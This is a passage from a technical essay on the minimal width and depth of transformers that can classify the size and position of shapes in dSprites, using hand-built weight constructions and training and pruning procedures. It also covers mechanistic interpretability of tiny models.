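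A researcher could reasonably make several of these choices differently. Someone who mainly wants a model to explain might not count weights of zero, since they need no explanation, and that would favour hand-built models. Patches of 16 pixels need more weights but leave only 17 attention weights to inspect per image instead of 65. A stricter threshold for accuracy or reliability could make the smallest model larger. Growing the family by adding the MLP before a second layer keeps the model shallow, but a researcher who finds MLPs harder to interpret than attention might prefer two attention-only layers, even if they have more weights.

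## Building a model by hand to see how little is needed

The search for the smallest transformer that can express a task can begin with setting weights by hand. In *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*, a post on the blog vgel.me, Theia Vogel spent an evening choosing every weight of a language model that continues the sequence "aabaabaab…". The model has one layer, one attention head, a width of 8 and no MLP.

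To continue this sequence, the model needs the last two letters, because b follows "aa" and a follows "ab" or "ba". Vogel gave each of the model's five positions and each of the two letters its own dimension, and kept the eighth for the result. The queries and keys use only the positions, and make each token after the first split its attention equally between itself and the token before it. The values turn a into 1 and b into −1. The average is therefore 1 after "aa" and 0 after a mixed pair, and the output weights translate 1 into b and 0 into a. Every weight has a known purpose, and the model got all 27 test predictions right.

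A width of 1 can be enough. Fraknói (2024), in *Solving Mathematical Problems with Transformers*, built a one-layer model that reads a string of 0s, 1s and 2s and decides whether it has more 0s or more 1s. The 2s are noise that the model has to ignore. Fraknói represents a 0 by a large number N, a 1 by N + 1 and a 2 by zero. An equals sign at the end of the string has a query of 1, so the softmax weights are proportional to exp(N) for a 0, exp(N + 1) for a 1, and 1 for a 2. With N = 20, each 0 gets about 485 million times the weight of a 2, and the noise drops out. The average is then

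y ≈ N + e n₁ / (n₀ + e n₁)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of 0s and 1s, and e is 2.718. If there are equally many of each, y is N + 0.731, and it rises as the share of 1s grows, so one threshold separates the two answers. (Fraknói's printed inequality points the wrong way. Swapping two signs in the readout fixes it.)

Recognising size and position takes little more than an average over tokens and a softmax that favours some of them. The models below are new and do not come from published work. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic behind them, but they have not yet been tested on dSprites.

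To keep the numbers round, suppose the largest square is 20 pixels wide. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (2026) starts its shapes at this size in a rebuilt version of dSprites. The six squares then have sides of 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 pixels and areas of 100, 144, 196, 256, 324 and 400. As in the family defined above, the image has 64 patches, each 8 pixels wide, which makes 65 tokens with the CLS token.

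### Size needs only an average

Let every weight in the patch embedding be 1 and every position vector be zero. Each patch then enters the network as a single number nⱼ, its count of white pixels. Let Q also be zero, so that the CLS token gives every token a weight of 1/65. If the CLS token starts at zero and V is 1, it receives A/65, where A is the number of white pixels in the whole image. Setting O to 65 turns this into A.

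The readout has to turn one number into six classes. If Aₖ is the area that belongs to class k, the score

2AₖA − Aₖ² = A² − (A − Aₖ)²

is highest for the class whose area is closest to A, because A² is the same for all six. Each score is a straight line when plotted against A. For a 14-pixel square, which has 196 white pixels, the score for the right class is 38,416. The neighbouring classes get 35,712 and 34,816.

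The model switches from one class to the next halfway between their areas, at 122, 170, 226, 290 and 362 pixels. This leaves some room for rounding in the original images. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* notes that their edges are visibly jagged, especially after rotation and rescaling. A 10-pixel square that gains an extra row and column through rounding has 121 white pixels, so it only just stays in the right class. Only a count of the white pixels in every image of a square would show for certain whether the six sizes overlap, and a short program can do this.

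One dimension is enough to carry the area, but the model also needs the six lines' different constants, −Aₖ². A width of 1 works if the readout has six bias terms, but the family defined above has no bias terms. Without them, each score at width 1 is a fixed multiple of the same number. The class with the largest multiplier has the highest score when that number is positive, and the class with the smallest multiplier does when it is negative, so the model can never predict the other four sizes.

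A second dimension solves this. The CLS token starts at (0, 1), and attention adds A to the first number and nothing to the second, so the token ends at (A, 1). The readout multiplies these numbers by 2Aₖ and −Aₖ². Width 2 is therefore the expressible minimum for size in this family, as long as pixel counts distinguish the six sizes. Attention selects nothing, so the transformer does the same job as a loop that sums the pixels.

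#### Why an average fails with three shapes

With several shapes, the same area can belong to different sizes, as the hearts and ellipses above showed. The rebuilt dSprites has the same problem. Its ellipse is twice as long as it is wide, so if it is 20 pixels long at full size, it covers about 101 pixels at size 0.8, almost the same as the smallest square.

A wider model could also use the pattern of white pixels inside the patches, but equal attention still wouldn't be enough. Averaging the patches has the same effect as adding all 64 together, cell by cell, into one 8 by 8 grid. Each class score is a weighted sum of the grid's cells, plus a constant. If the shape moves one pixel at a time through all 64 possible alignments with the patches, every white pixel lands once on every cell of the grid. A class's average score over the 64 alignments is therefore again a straight-line function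 of the area alone.

If the right class scores highest at every alignment, it must also have the highest average score. But with straight lines, each class can score highest only on one unbroken range of areas. Size 0.8 would have to score highest at 101 for the ellipse and at 256 for the square, so it would also score highest at 144, the area of a square of size 0.6. A one-layer model with equal attention must therefore get some images wrong, however wide it is. The estimated pixel counts for the original dSprites lead to the same conflict. Size 0.9 would have to score highest at 185 for the heart and 236 for the ellipse, but a heart of size 1.0 has an area of 228.

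### Position needs attention that depends on the image

The position vectors seem the natural way to tell the model where the shape is, but equal attention makes them useless. The CLS token receives

(c + E Σⱼ pⱼ + Σⱼ tⱼ) / 65

and the sum of the position vectors tⱼ is the same for every image. All that varies is the stacked 8 by 8 grid, which doesn't change when the shape moves by exactly one patch. If the 32 columns are one pixel apart, four columns share each alignment. The model can then get the column right at most a quarter of the time, and both coordinates one time in 16. Some shapes are even worse. An upright 16-pixel square covers every cell of the stacked grid exactly four times wherever it lies, so the average contains no information about its position.

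Attention can also depend only on a patch's position, which is enough to build the rule of de Mijolla and colleagues, who sorted images by the number of white pixels in the top half. If the position vectors lower the scores of the bottom 32 patches by 20, each of them gets about two billionths of the weight of a top-half patch, and the CLS token receives an average over the top half. This still takes only two dimensions. But the same patches count in every image, so the result is again an area, in this case the white area in the top half. Their rule gave the lowest class to a sprite of the largest size that lay entirely in the bottom half.

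To find the shape, the model has to combine how white a patch is with where the patch lies. Softmax attention can do this if the weight depends on the white pixels and the value contains the coordinates. Let uⱼ and vⱼ be the horizontal and vertical distances, in pixels, from the centre of the image to the centre of patch j. The horizontal distances are −28, −20, −12, −4, 4, 12, 20 and 28. Each patch enters the network as (nⱼ, uⱼ, vⱼ), and its attention score is βnⱼ, where β is a constant that sets how strongly attention favours white patches. The CLS token receives the weighted average of the coordinates:

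û = Σⱼ exp(βnⱼ) uⱼ / Σⱼ exp(βnⱼ)

The vertical estimate works the same way. If the CLS token starts at (1, 0, 0), it can end at (1, û, v̂), and the score 2xₖû − xₖ² is highest for the column xₖ closest to û. Computer-vision researchers often use this kind of average to locate points in an image. *Latent Particle World Models* (2026) calls it a spatial softmax, or soft-argmax, and describes it as computing an expected coordinate instead of choosing a single one.

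#### What the black patches do to the answer

A β of about 0.108 gives a fully white patch 1,000 times the weight of an empty one. If a 16-pixel square covers four patches exactly, those four patches have a total weight of 4,000. The 60 empty patches and the CLS token have a weight of about 1 each, so together they take 61/4,061 of the attention, or 1.5%.

This small share pulls the estimate towards the centre of the image. If the square's centre is 16 pixels right of the image's centre, the model estimates 15.74. *Bias-Compensated Integral Regression for Human Pose Estimation* (2023) describes the same bias in networks that locate a person's joints. The softmax gives some weight even to places where the network detected nothing, and the error grows with distance from the centre.

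An error of a quarter of a pixel is small enough here. *Deep Learning Methods for Proximal Inference via Maximum Moment Restriction* (2022) lists the columns as evenly spaced, and they are about one pixel apart, so the model picks the right one as long as its error is below about half a pixel. A larger β would reduce the background's share further.

Smaller shapes cause much larger errors. The CLS token's query never changes in a one-layer model, so the head can't compare patches with one another, for example to find the whitest one. Other patches affect a patch's weight only through the softmax's denominator. A 10-pixel square centred on the corner where four patches meet puts 25 white pixels in each. Each of these patches has about 15 times the weight of an empty one. Their total weight is 59 and the background's is 61, so more than half of the attention goes to tokens with no white pixels.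 If the square's centre is 8 pixels to the right of the image's centre, the model estimates 3.7.

#### Partly covered patches

Most squares cover some patches only partly, and strong attention gives these patches too little weight. A half-covered patch should count half as much as a fully covered one. With β at 0.108, it counts about a thirtieth as much, because halving the exponent reduces the weight before normalisation from 1,000 to its square root, about 32.

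A larger β makes this worse. When the softmax is sharply peaked, the average lies close to the point with the highest score, as *2D/3D Pose Estimation and Action Recognition using Multitask Deep Learning* (2018) explains for its soft-argmax layer. This works when the highest score marks the joint to be located, but when a shape covers several patches, the whitest patch may not be at the shape's centre. Suppose a 16-pixel square spans pixels 1 to 17 to the right of the image's centre, which puts the square's centre at 9. The only patches it fills across their whole width are centred at 12, so a very large β gives 12 instead of 9.

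Averaging over a coarse grid can still be precise. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) uses this method to locate points on a runway and reports that it can achieve sub-pixel precision. But its weights come from a trained convolutional network, which can learn to spread them suitably around each point, while the weights in the hand-built model are fixed by the pixel count.

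#### Weak attention gives the exact centre

Making attention much weaker solves both problems. If βn is close to zero, exp(βn) is almost exactly 1 + βn, which grows linearly with the number of white pixels. The coordinates of the 64 patches add up to zero, so the constant 1 cancels out of the weighted sum. This leaves β times the sum of nⱼuⱼ, so a half-covered patch counts half as much as a full one.

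The model still treats every white pixel as if it lay at the centre of its patch. To correct this, let rⱼ be the sum of the white pixels' horizontal distances from that centre. This is a weighted sum of the patch's pixels, so the embedding matrix can compute it. (*UnsuperPoint* (2019) also combines a coarse and a fine position. Its network predicts a point's place within each 8 by 8 region and adds the number of the region's column.) If the token contains uⱼ + βrⱼ in place of uⱼ, the weighted sum becomes

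Σⱼ exp(βnⱼ) (uⱼ + βrⱼ) ≈ β Σⱼ (nⱼuⱼ + rⱼ) = βM

where M is again the sum of the white pixels' horizontal coordinates. The same head can average nⱼ as well, which gives A. The softmax divides both by the same total, and this doesn't change which class wins. After O rescales the results, the CLS token holds something very close to A, M and the vertical counterpart of M, up to a common factor. The readout can then use the linear baseline's rule, 2xₖM − xₖ²A. The result is the same classifier, except that it now works through attention and an embedding that all patches share.

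The table compares the estimates for three upright squares, each with its top edge on the boundary between two rows of patches. Columns are measured in pixels to the right of the image's centre. β is 0.108 for strong attention and 0.0001 for weak attention.

| Square | True column | Strong attention | Weak attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 pixels wide | 7 | 6.22 | 6.98 |
| 20 pixels wide | 7 | 7.81 | 6.98 |
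| 12 pixels wide | 8 | 6.83 | 7.98 |

With strong attention, no readout that uses only the horizontal estimate can give the right column every time. It would have to output column 7 at estimates of 6.22 and 7.81, and therefore also at 6.83, where the right answer is column 8. With weak attention, all three estimates are within a fiftieth of a pixel of the correct value.

Very weak attention requires some numerical precision because the model subtracts large contributions that almost cancel. With 32-bit numbers, rounding should shift the estimate by at most about a tenth of a pixel for the smallest square, and usually by much less. Jagged edges are a greater concern, because if the true width of an upright square isn't a whole number of pixels, the centre of its white pixels can lie almost half a pixel from its labelled position. The weak-attention model should pass the test, but it has little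 margin on such images, and only running it on all of them can show whether it reaches 99%.

A map of this model's attention would look almost uniform, because a fully white patch gets only 1.0064 times the weight of an empty one. But setting Q to zero would make the weights exactly equal, and the model would then lose the shape's position. The size model already has exactly equal weights.

A width of 2 can't work for position in this family. Without bias terms, multiplying the CLS token's two numbers by the same positive constant doesn't change the answer, so only the direction of the vector they form matters. As this direction turns through a full circle, each column can have the highest score on only one unbroken arc, and so can each row. The predicted column and row therefore change at most 32 times each, which gives at most 64 of the 1,024 combinations the task needs. If the jagged edges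 don't cause too many errors, width 3 is the expressible minimum for position.

### Layer normalisation removes the signal

None of these models uses layer normalisation, which a standard ViT applies before attention. In *Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm*, Riechers (2024) describes how layer normalisation first subtracts the average of a vector's components from each component, then rescales the result to a length of about √N, where N is the width. Finally, it stretches and shifts the components by learned amounts that don't depend on the input.

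Layer normalisation can't be used at width 1, because the average is the number itself and subtracting it leaves zero for every image. Fraknói's general description of a transformer includes layer normalisation, but his width-1 construction leaves it out.

At width 2, layer normalisation subtracts the average, leaving two numbers that differ only in sign, and rescales them to (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The only information left is which component was larger. In the size model, each patch enters the network as (nⱼ, 0). After layer normalisation, every patch with at least one white pixel looks the same, so the head can count only how many patches the shape touches. A 12-pixel square and a 16-pixel square can each touch four patches or nine, depending on where they lie.

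At width 2, the white-pixel count can survive normalisation only because implementations add a small constant, by default 0.00001, to the variance before dividing by its square root. Riechers points out that this constant's effect isn't always negligible. If all the values in the model are far below 0.003, roughly the square root of the constant, the rescaling is almost linear and preserves the count. Otherwise the model needs a third dimension. If a patch enters as (n, 6,400, −n − 6,400), where n is its white-pixel count, its first component after normalisation is 0.0061 when the patch is half white and 0.0122 when it is fully white. The large fixed number keeps the vector's length nearly constant, so the rescaling hardly distorts the count. When the added constant is negligible, normalisation at width 3 leaves only an angle, a single number that is enough for size but not for position,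 which has two coordinates.

RMSNorm, a common variant of LayerNorm, keeps only the rescaling step (*On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization*, 2024). It would preserve a token's sign at width 1 and its direction at width 2, so it loses less than LayerNorm, but it still removes a patch's white-pixel count if the token contains nothing else.

Vogel removed layer normalisation for convenience, because it turned the model's 1s and 0s into 1.732 and −0.577, which made the weights hard to reason about. Vogel could have reversed this with a fixed scale and shift, since every token started with two 1s and six 0s. But no fixed correction would work for the size model, because the number of white pixels differs from patch to patch.

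### Counting the weights

The table gives the total number of weights, as the definition above requires, and then the number that aren't zero. The image's 32 columns and 32 rows are assumed to lie at whole-pixel coordinates from −15 to 16.

| Model | Width | All weights | Nonzero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 2 | 286 | 79 |
| Size, with six bias terms | 1 | 145 | 78 |
| Position, strong attention | 3 | 615 | 323 |
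| Position, weak attention | 3 | 615 | 453 |

Allowing bias terms nearly halves the size model's full parameter count but removes only one nonzero weight, because most of the parameters it removes are zeros, such as those in the unused position vectors. The two position models have the same full count, but the one with strong attention has 130 fewer nonzero weights. Almost all of those weights encode where white pixels are within their patches, so leaving them out makes the model less accurate.

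The position model has 329 more weights than the size model, but only 20 of these are in attention. Another 180 are in the readout, which needs 64 scores instead of six, and the remaining 129 come from giving every patch, every position and the CLS token a third dimension.

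## Training smaller and smaller models

In theory, a width of 2 is enough for size and 3 for position, but training may not find models that small. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to train them. The closest measurements come from the eight models that Yash Vadi had trained by March 2024 to classify the shape in a dSprites image. Joseph gives their accuracy in the README.

| Layers | Attention and MLPs | Attention-only |
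|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.535 | 0.459 |
| 2 | 0.996 | 0.685 |
| 3 | 1.000 | 0.774 |
| 4 | 1.000 | 0.991 |

Guessing among three shapes gives an accuracy of 0.333. With MLPs, nearly all the improvement comes from adding the second layer. Without MLPs, it takes four layers to get above 0.99. Vadi's attention-only models for ImageNet barely improved after the second layer, with accuracies of 0.11, 0.16, 0.17 and 0.17 at one to four layers. The accuracy of the versions with MLPs rose steadily from 0.16 to 0.33.

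Comparing models with the same number of weights gives a different picture of the shape results. At width d, an MLP with the usual 4d hidden units has 8d² weights, twice as many as an attention layer. If all eight models have a width of 512, one layer with an MLP has as many weights as three attention-only layers, about 3.1 million without the embedding and readout. The three attention-only layers did much better, with 0.774 against 0.535. Four attention-only layers, with 4.2 million weights, came close to two layers with MLPs, which have 6.3 million. For shape, extra depth may be a better use of weights than MLPs.

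This comparison depends on the models' width, which is poorly documented. Prisma's card for the one-layer attention-only model gives a width of 512 and eight heads. The card for the two-layer model repeats that code, including the one-layer setting, so it doesn't confirm that the other models have the same width. The models' names, which run from "tiny" to "medium", seem to refer only to depth.

Neither card gives a patch size or the number of seeds. The ImageNet models' settings can't be assumed to match, because Prisma's one-layer model for photographs has four heads instead of eight. It is also unclear whether the shape models use layer normalisation. The card *ImageNet Results* mentions that the dSprites experiment had the same two variants, with and without MLPs, and then that the team left out normalisation, but the latter may apply only to the photograph models.

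Vadi's results are therefore weak evidence about how small a model for size or position can be. Vadi varied depth and MLPs but apparently not width, and the task was harder. One layer with equal attention can find the size of a square, but it can't reliably tell hearts from ellipses. By the earlier estimates, the smallest heart covers 57 pixels, the smallest ellipse 73 and the next heart 82. The model would have to score "heart" highest at 57 and 82 pixels but "ellipse" highest at 73, which the averaging argument in the previous section rules out.

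The table also doesn't show why a model did badly. The three-layer attention-only model may be too small for the task, or its training may have stopped too early or started from unlucky initial weights.

### A procedure for the search

The search should begin with a model far larger than necessary, such as two layers with MLPs at width 512, since Vadi's two-layer model with MLPs nearly solved the harder task. If a model like this can't learn size or position, the problem is probably in the data or the code.

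One likely cause is the order of the images. The chip company Cerebras explains in its documentation that dSprites varies one factor at a time, starting with vertical position. Size changes much more slowly, so the file contains all squares of one size before any of the next. If a program trains on the first 80% of the squares and tests on the rest, the test set consists of every square of the largest size and a fifth of those one size smaller. A classifier trained without the largest size can get at most one test image in six right, which is the same as chance. Even with a proper split, a program that doesn't shuffle its training images would go through about 150 batches of 256 squares before the size changed.

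According to Joseph, Prisma's training code automatically splits the data into training and test sets if the user doesn't supply a test set. Anyone who wants to hold out particular combinations of size and position must therefore supply their own split.

Once the large model works, the researcher can shrink it one dimension at a time. It makes sense to remove the MLPs first, because *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh et al., 2025) describes attention-only models as easier to analyse mathematically. The researcher can then remove the second layer and the extra heads, and after that halve the width repeatedly, from 512 down to 2, until the model fails. If width 8 works and width 4 doesn't, the researcher should try 7, 6 and 5. Widths 3 and 2 should be tried too, because one of Zarechnev's adders failed at width 6 but worked at width 5.

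Each model size needs its own learning rate. The Adam training algorithm moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. A class score is a sum over the model's dimensions, so one update to the readout weights can change the score up to 256 times as much at width 512 as at width 2. A rate that suits the large model may therefore be much too low for the small one. Without retuning, the researcher could conclude that a model is too small for the task when the problem is its learning rate.

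A reasonable plan is to try five learning rates between 0.0003 and 0.03 at each width, with three seeds per rate, then test the best rate on ten new seeds, for 25 runs per width. The original seeds shouldn't count in the final test, because chance results on them helped determine which rate was chosen.

Training a model this small takes too little computation to justify running fewer seeds. At width 2 with 8-pixel patches, the model needs 26,144 multiplications per image. Calculating the weight changes takes roughly 52,000 more, so 100,000 steps of 256 images take about two trillion multiplications. A modern graphics processor could in principle do that in under a second. In practice, the fixed overhead of starting each step takes much longer, but training many seeds side by side spreads that overhead across them.

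#### Combining depth and width

Shrinking width and depth one at a time can stop the search before it reaches the smallest model that works. *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023) describes a method for choosing the width and depth of a vision transformer together. The resulting model performed about as well as models more than twice its size when pre-trained with the same amount of compute. Those models are far larger than dSprites requires, but width and depth also trade off in small models.

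In the attention-only family defined above, a position model with L layers and width d has 4Ld² + 193d weights. A one-layer model of width 4 has 836 weights, and a two-layer model of width 3 has 651. Even a seven-layer model of width 3 has 831, fewer than the one-layer model of width 4. Each extra layer at width 3 adds 36 weights, while reducing the width by one removes 193 weights outside the attention layers and more within them.

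Suppose one layer trains well at width 4 but not at width 3. A researcher who only narrows the model would stop at 836 weights and never try the smaller two-layer model. This fits the definition above, which adds a layer only if every width fails. To find the fewest weights regardless of depth, the researcher also has to test combinations of width and depth.

### What it means when every seed fails

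Suppose 20 seeds all fail to produce a working model at some width. If training succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when p is 0.139, so the success rate is probably below about 14%. Ten failures would give a limit of 26%, and 100 failures a limit of 3%.

A success rate below 14% can still be well above zero. Zarechnev's 75-parameter adder originally worked on about one seed in ten, and a model with that success rate would fail on 20 out of 20 seeds about 12% of the time. The limit also applies only to the researcher's training procedure. A different learning rate, a longer run or another way of choosing the starting weights might succeed.

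*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (Muşat, 2024) gives an example of training that fails although a solution exists. The task is to follow a chain of links. If Alice lives in Switzerland, Bob lives with Alice and Charlie lives with Bob, then finding out where Charlie lives takes three links. The training data uses random vectors of four numbers instead of words. Each input contains four chains mixed together, and the model has to give the last item of each.

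Muşat trained 64 transformers on chains of three links, eight for each depth from one to eight layers. Each had a width of 128 and eight heads per layer, and trained for 10,000 steps. All 64 failed, with mean squared errors above 0.7. Always answering with zeros would give an error of 1. Answering with the average of the four final items would give 0.75, so the failed models may have learned where the chains end without learning which query belongs to which chain.

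Muşat then trained another 64 models to give every item along the chain instead of only the last. This worked much better, even though the chains now had five links. The models always learned the links in order, and the later links required more layers. Muşat calls the extra answers an "implicit curriculum", because they give the model a series of easier tasks on the way to the hard one.

Three further models, with 12 layers and one head per layer, learned chains of three links in this way and reached errors below 0.01. Their answers include the last item, so deleting the other outputs leaves a model that solves the original task. This proves that suitable weights exist for that architecture. The failed models were shallower, but the three successful ones each relied on only four heads, so the deeper of the failed models probably had enough capacity too.

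Under some simplifying assumptions about attention, Muşat proves that D links require at least log₃(2D) layers. For three links this is 1.63, so at least two layers are needed and the one-layer models were bound to fail. The group of 64 therefore included some models that could not have solved the task and others that probably could have, but all ended with errors above 0.7. Someone who saw only those errors could have concluded that eight layers were too few.

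Size and position should be easier to train for, because a partly correct answer lowers the loss. A model with no information about the column can do no better than give all 32 the same probability, which makes the usual training loss ln 32, or 3.47. If it learns only whether the shape is in the left or right half, the loss falls to ln 16, or 2.77. Training can therefore improve the answer gradually, whereas finding the first link of Muşat's chain doesn't help predict the last item until the model can follow the other links.

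If small position models still fail, a researcher could copy Muşat's method by adding outputs that predict which half and which quarter of the image contain the shape. The researcher could remove these outputs after training. They would still be part of the stated training procedure, so a success would count towards the trainable minimum for that procedure but not for ordinary training.

### Starting from a larger model or from hand-set weights

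Pruning is another way to get a small model. The researcher trains a large one, removes parts that contribute little, and usually trains the rest a little more. Setting individual weights to zero doesn't help, because the definition above still counts them, so the researcher has to remove whole layers, heads or dimensions.

Muşat's 12-layer models suggest that pruning can shrink a model considerably, since only four heads contributed to the result. But Muşat points out that three heads would have been enough, and none of the three models learned that solution. Pruning a trained model tends to preserve the method it learned, even if a smaller one exists. Pruning can also reduce accuracy. In a 24-layer model without MLPs, trained on chains of four links, the error rose from 0.031 to 0.045 after Muşat's ablations.

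Much of the pruning is exact for a model with one layer, one head, no MLP and no layer normalisation. A researcher can train the model at width 512, multiply out its matrices as described earlier and rebuild it at width 7 for size, or 65 for position, without changing any answer. Further pruning, down to widths 2 and 3, would be approximate.

If a pruned model passes the tests, the smallest transformer that can represent a solution is no larger than that model. The smallest one that can learn a solution when trained from scratch may be larger. The same is true of a hand-built model that passes.

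A researcher can test how close to a solution training has to start by adding random noise to the weights of a hand-built model, then training it to see whether it recovers. The test is repeated with more noise each time until training fails. If a small amount of noise prevents recovery, training from random weights will probably fail too.

The hand-built size model needs rescaling before this test. For a 14-pixel square, its score for the right class is 2,704 higher than the next best, so the training loss is zero to within the computer's precision and the weights don't move. The model would stay accurate, but that would tell us nothing about training. Dividing all the scores by 10,000 reduces the gap to 0.27 without changing any answer, which leaves a loss that training can reduce. No weight in the rescaled model has to be larger than 8, so training from a random start could plausibly reach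 it.

The position model may be much harder to find. It relies on very weak attention, and moving the smallest square by one column changes the average that the CLS token receives by only about 0.00015, which later weights have to magnify. Random weights are unlikely to start near such finely balanced values, so training may need extra dimensions for position even if it finds the size model at width 2, though nobody has tested this.

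A researcher could also set the position model's attention scores by hand and keep them fixed while training the rest of the model. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers* (2024) reports a similar experiment, in which a new model received a trained model's attention patterns and learned everything else from scratch. The new model performed about as well on later tasks as a pre-trained one. If the position model can be trained this way at a width where ordinary training fails, the difficulty lies in learning where to attend. The attention weights would have to be copied precisely, because in the hand-built model they are almost equal, and rounding them to two decimals would erase the shape's position.

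### How the search can go wrong

A model that needs more training can look like one that is too small. The clearest sign that it needs more training is accuracy that is still rising when the run ends, but a model whose accuracy is flat may also need more. Muşat's 24-layer model learned slowly for about 450 of its 800 epochs, or passes through the training data, before it suddenly learned the first link. A researcher should therefore train the largest model that failed for several times as many steps before concluding that it is too small. Vadi's three-layer attention-only model may also have needed more training. Anyone can test whether it was still improving, because Prisma published intermediate checkpoints of each model, named after the number of images it had trained on.

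Luck can also make a model look better than it is. If a procedure works 80% of the time, it has a 38% chance of passing a test that requires success on at least nine of ten seeds. If five widths all have that success rate, there is a 90% chance that at least one passes. Testing the smallest passing model on ten more seeds reduces this risk, because a procedure with an 80% success rate would pass both times only 14% of the time.

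A model that has learned a shortcut in the data usually does worse on the held-out images than on the rest. With the split specified above, a size model that labels every square in the top left large, but is otherwise perfect, would get 87.5% of all images right and none of the held-out ones. A model that is slightly too small could have a similar overall accuracy, but making this model bigger wouldn't fix its errors.

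When more than one pass mark sounds reasonable, a researcher who picks one after seeing the results can choose which model wins. If Vadi's models all have the same width, the four-layer attention-only model has the fewest weights of those above 99%, but at 99.5% the winner is the two-layer model with MLPs. Readers can check that the pass mark wasn't picked this way only if the researcher published it before the first run.

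Joseph asks people who contribute models to Prisma to document the dataset, the order of the images, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule, the hardware and the training curves, and to save frequent checkpoints. This list is good for a single model, but it omits seeds and failed runs, which a claim about the smallest model depends on. The table adds both and shows what the README and model cards contain for the shape models. The README refers readers to a separate report for the full training setup.

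| Item | What a finished search should report | README and model cards for the shape models |
|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | Accuracy and reliability required, with the date of publication | None |
| Data | Shapes, labels, split and order of the images | Three shapes, no split or order |
| Architecture | Patch size, layer normalisation, width and heads for every model | Width and heads for one layer, no patch size, normalisation unclear |
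| Sizes tried | Every combination of depth, width, heads and MLPs, including failures | One to four layers, with and without MLPs |
| Learning rate | All rates tried at each size and the rule for choosing one | None |
| Length of training | Steps and batch size, plus a longer run of the largest model that failed | Number of images in each checkpoint's name |
| Seeds | Successes and total runs at each size | None |
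| Accuracy | Held-out images, all images and the worst size, column or row, for every seed | One figure per model |
| Baselines | Pixel count, linear classifier and hand-built model | None |
| Saved weights | Checkpoints from successful and failed runs | Several checkpoints per model |
| Result | Smallest model that passed, and the 95% limit on the success rate of each smaller one that never worked | No claim about the smallest model |

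## Working out how a small model does it

A model that passes the tests has only a few hundred parameters, but its accuracy doesn't show how it computes its answers. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how a transformer much like the one-layer models above computes its answers. That transformer has one attention head and no MLP, reads four numbers between 0 and 63, and outputs the largest. The steps of the analysis also suit a model for size or position.

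They began by multiplying the weight matrices together to get two tables, which show what the head attends to and what it passes on. The first contains the attention scores, which depend almost entirely on the number the head is attending to. Raising that number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4. The second shows how attending to a number changes the output scores. For numbers above about 6, the number's own score rises most, so the head copies what it attends to.

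In a vision transformer, the picture and position numbers described earlier replace these tables. With 8-pixel patches, the attention rule has an 8 by 8 picture and 65 position numbers, and so does each class score. These matrix products are easier to interpret than the separate matrices, because a model's dimensions can be mixed in many ways without changing any of its answers. Two models trained from different seeds can therefore use the same method but have completely different matrices.

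The next step is to state the algorithm in words, precisely enough that a person could compute the answer without the model. In Gross and colleagues' model, the algorithm is to attend mostly to the largest number and copy it. This implies the order of the numbers shouldn't matter. When they zeroed the part of the attention scores that depends on order, average accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%.

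Researchers should write down such predictions before making the change. Some changes can't test them, such as using activation patching to replace the head's whole output with its output from another image. In the one-layer models here, that output is the only thing that differs between images, so the swap always transfers the whole answer, whatever the algorithm. Combining the attention weights from one image with the value vectors from another is more informative.

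The researcher then compares the algorithm's answers with the model's on every image. The images the model gets wrong matter most, because an algorithm that always gives the right answer will agree with a 99% accurate model 99% of the time, even if the model works differently. A good explanation also predicts which images the model gets wrong and what it answers instead. In the model of Gross and colleagues, copying is unreliable only for the smallest numbers. They calculate that this affects about 0.012% of sequences, but the average error rate is about 0.08%, so most of the mistakes must have another cause.

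Finally, the analysis has to be repeated on other seeds. Gross and colleagues interpreted one model in detail, then checked that the same measurements held for all 151 they had trained. Even if ten out of ten seeds match an explanation, up to a quarter of all seeds could still work differently.

### The last even number

In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a model with one layer, one head and a width of 2, so that a 2D plot can show every vector exactly. The model reads up to eight tokens, each a number from 0 to 10 or a plus sign. After a plus sign, it must output the most recent even number.

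The example sequence is 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, and the right answer is 6. The model first maps each token to a point in the plane by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position. The even numbers are spread out in this plane, while the odd numbers, which the model has little need to tell apart, are bunched together. The plus sign lies far from both. The position vectors are arranged in order from first to last, so a 4 at the start of the sequence has a slightly different point from a 4 in the middle.

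Attention then selects the 6. The final plus sign's query gives higher scores to even numbers than to odd ones, and higher scores to later even numbers than to earlier ones. The sequence has even numbers in the first, fourth and fifth places, so the 6 in the fifth place gets the highest score. The head's output for the final plus sign is therefore almost a copy of the 6's value vector.

The model adds this output to the plus sign's point. That point already lies in the half of the plane where the model predicts even numbers, but the plus sign alone doesn't determine which one. Adding the value vector moves the point into the zone for 6, and the MLP and the readout turn this location into a prediction of 6. At the earlier plus sign, the model does the same and predicts 4, the only even number before it.

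The attention part of this account rests on more than one example. Mahajne and Moldwin plotted the plus sign's scores for every token in every place, and the error rate on held-out sequences was close to zero. But they report no ablations. A good test would be to give all keys the same position vector. If the account is right, the model should still be correct when only one even number comes before the plus sign, but start making mistakes when there are several different ones. They could also test every input, since only about 36 million full-length sequences end in a plus sign.

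Mahajne and Moldwin explain less about the MLP, which has 32 hidden units and around 60% of the model's weights. They map which answer the model gives at each point of the plane, but don't explain how the hidden units produce those answers. The map is still very informative because, at width 2, the MLP's input is only two numbers. They claim "near-complete interpretability" only for the attention and embedding pathway, which seems fair.

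They also studied a single trained model with the default seed, and point out that models trained with other seeds might arrange the plane differently. The smallest transformer that can express size recognition also has a width of 2, so the same kind of plot would show everything in it. The position model needs a third dimension.

### The name that appears once

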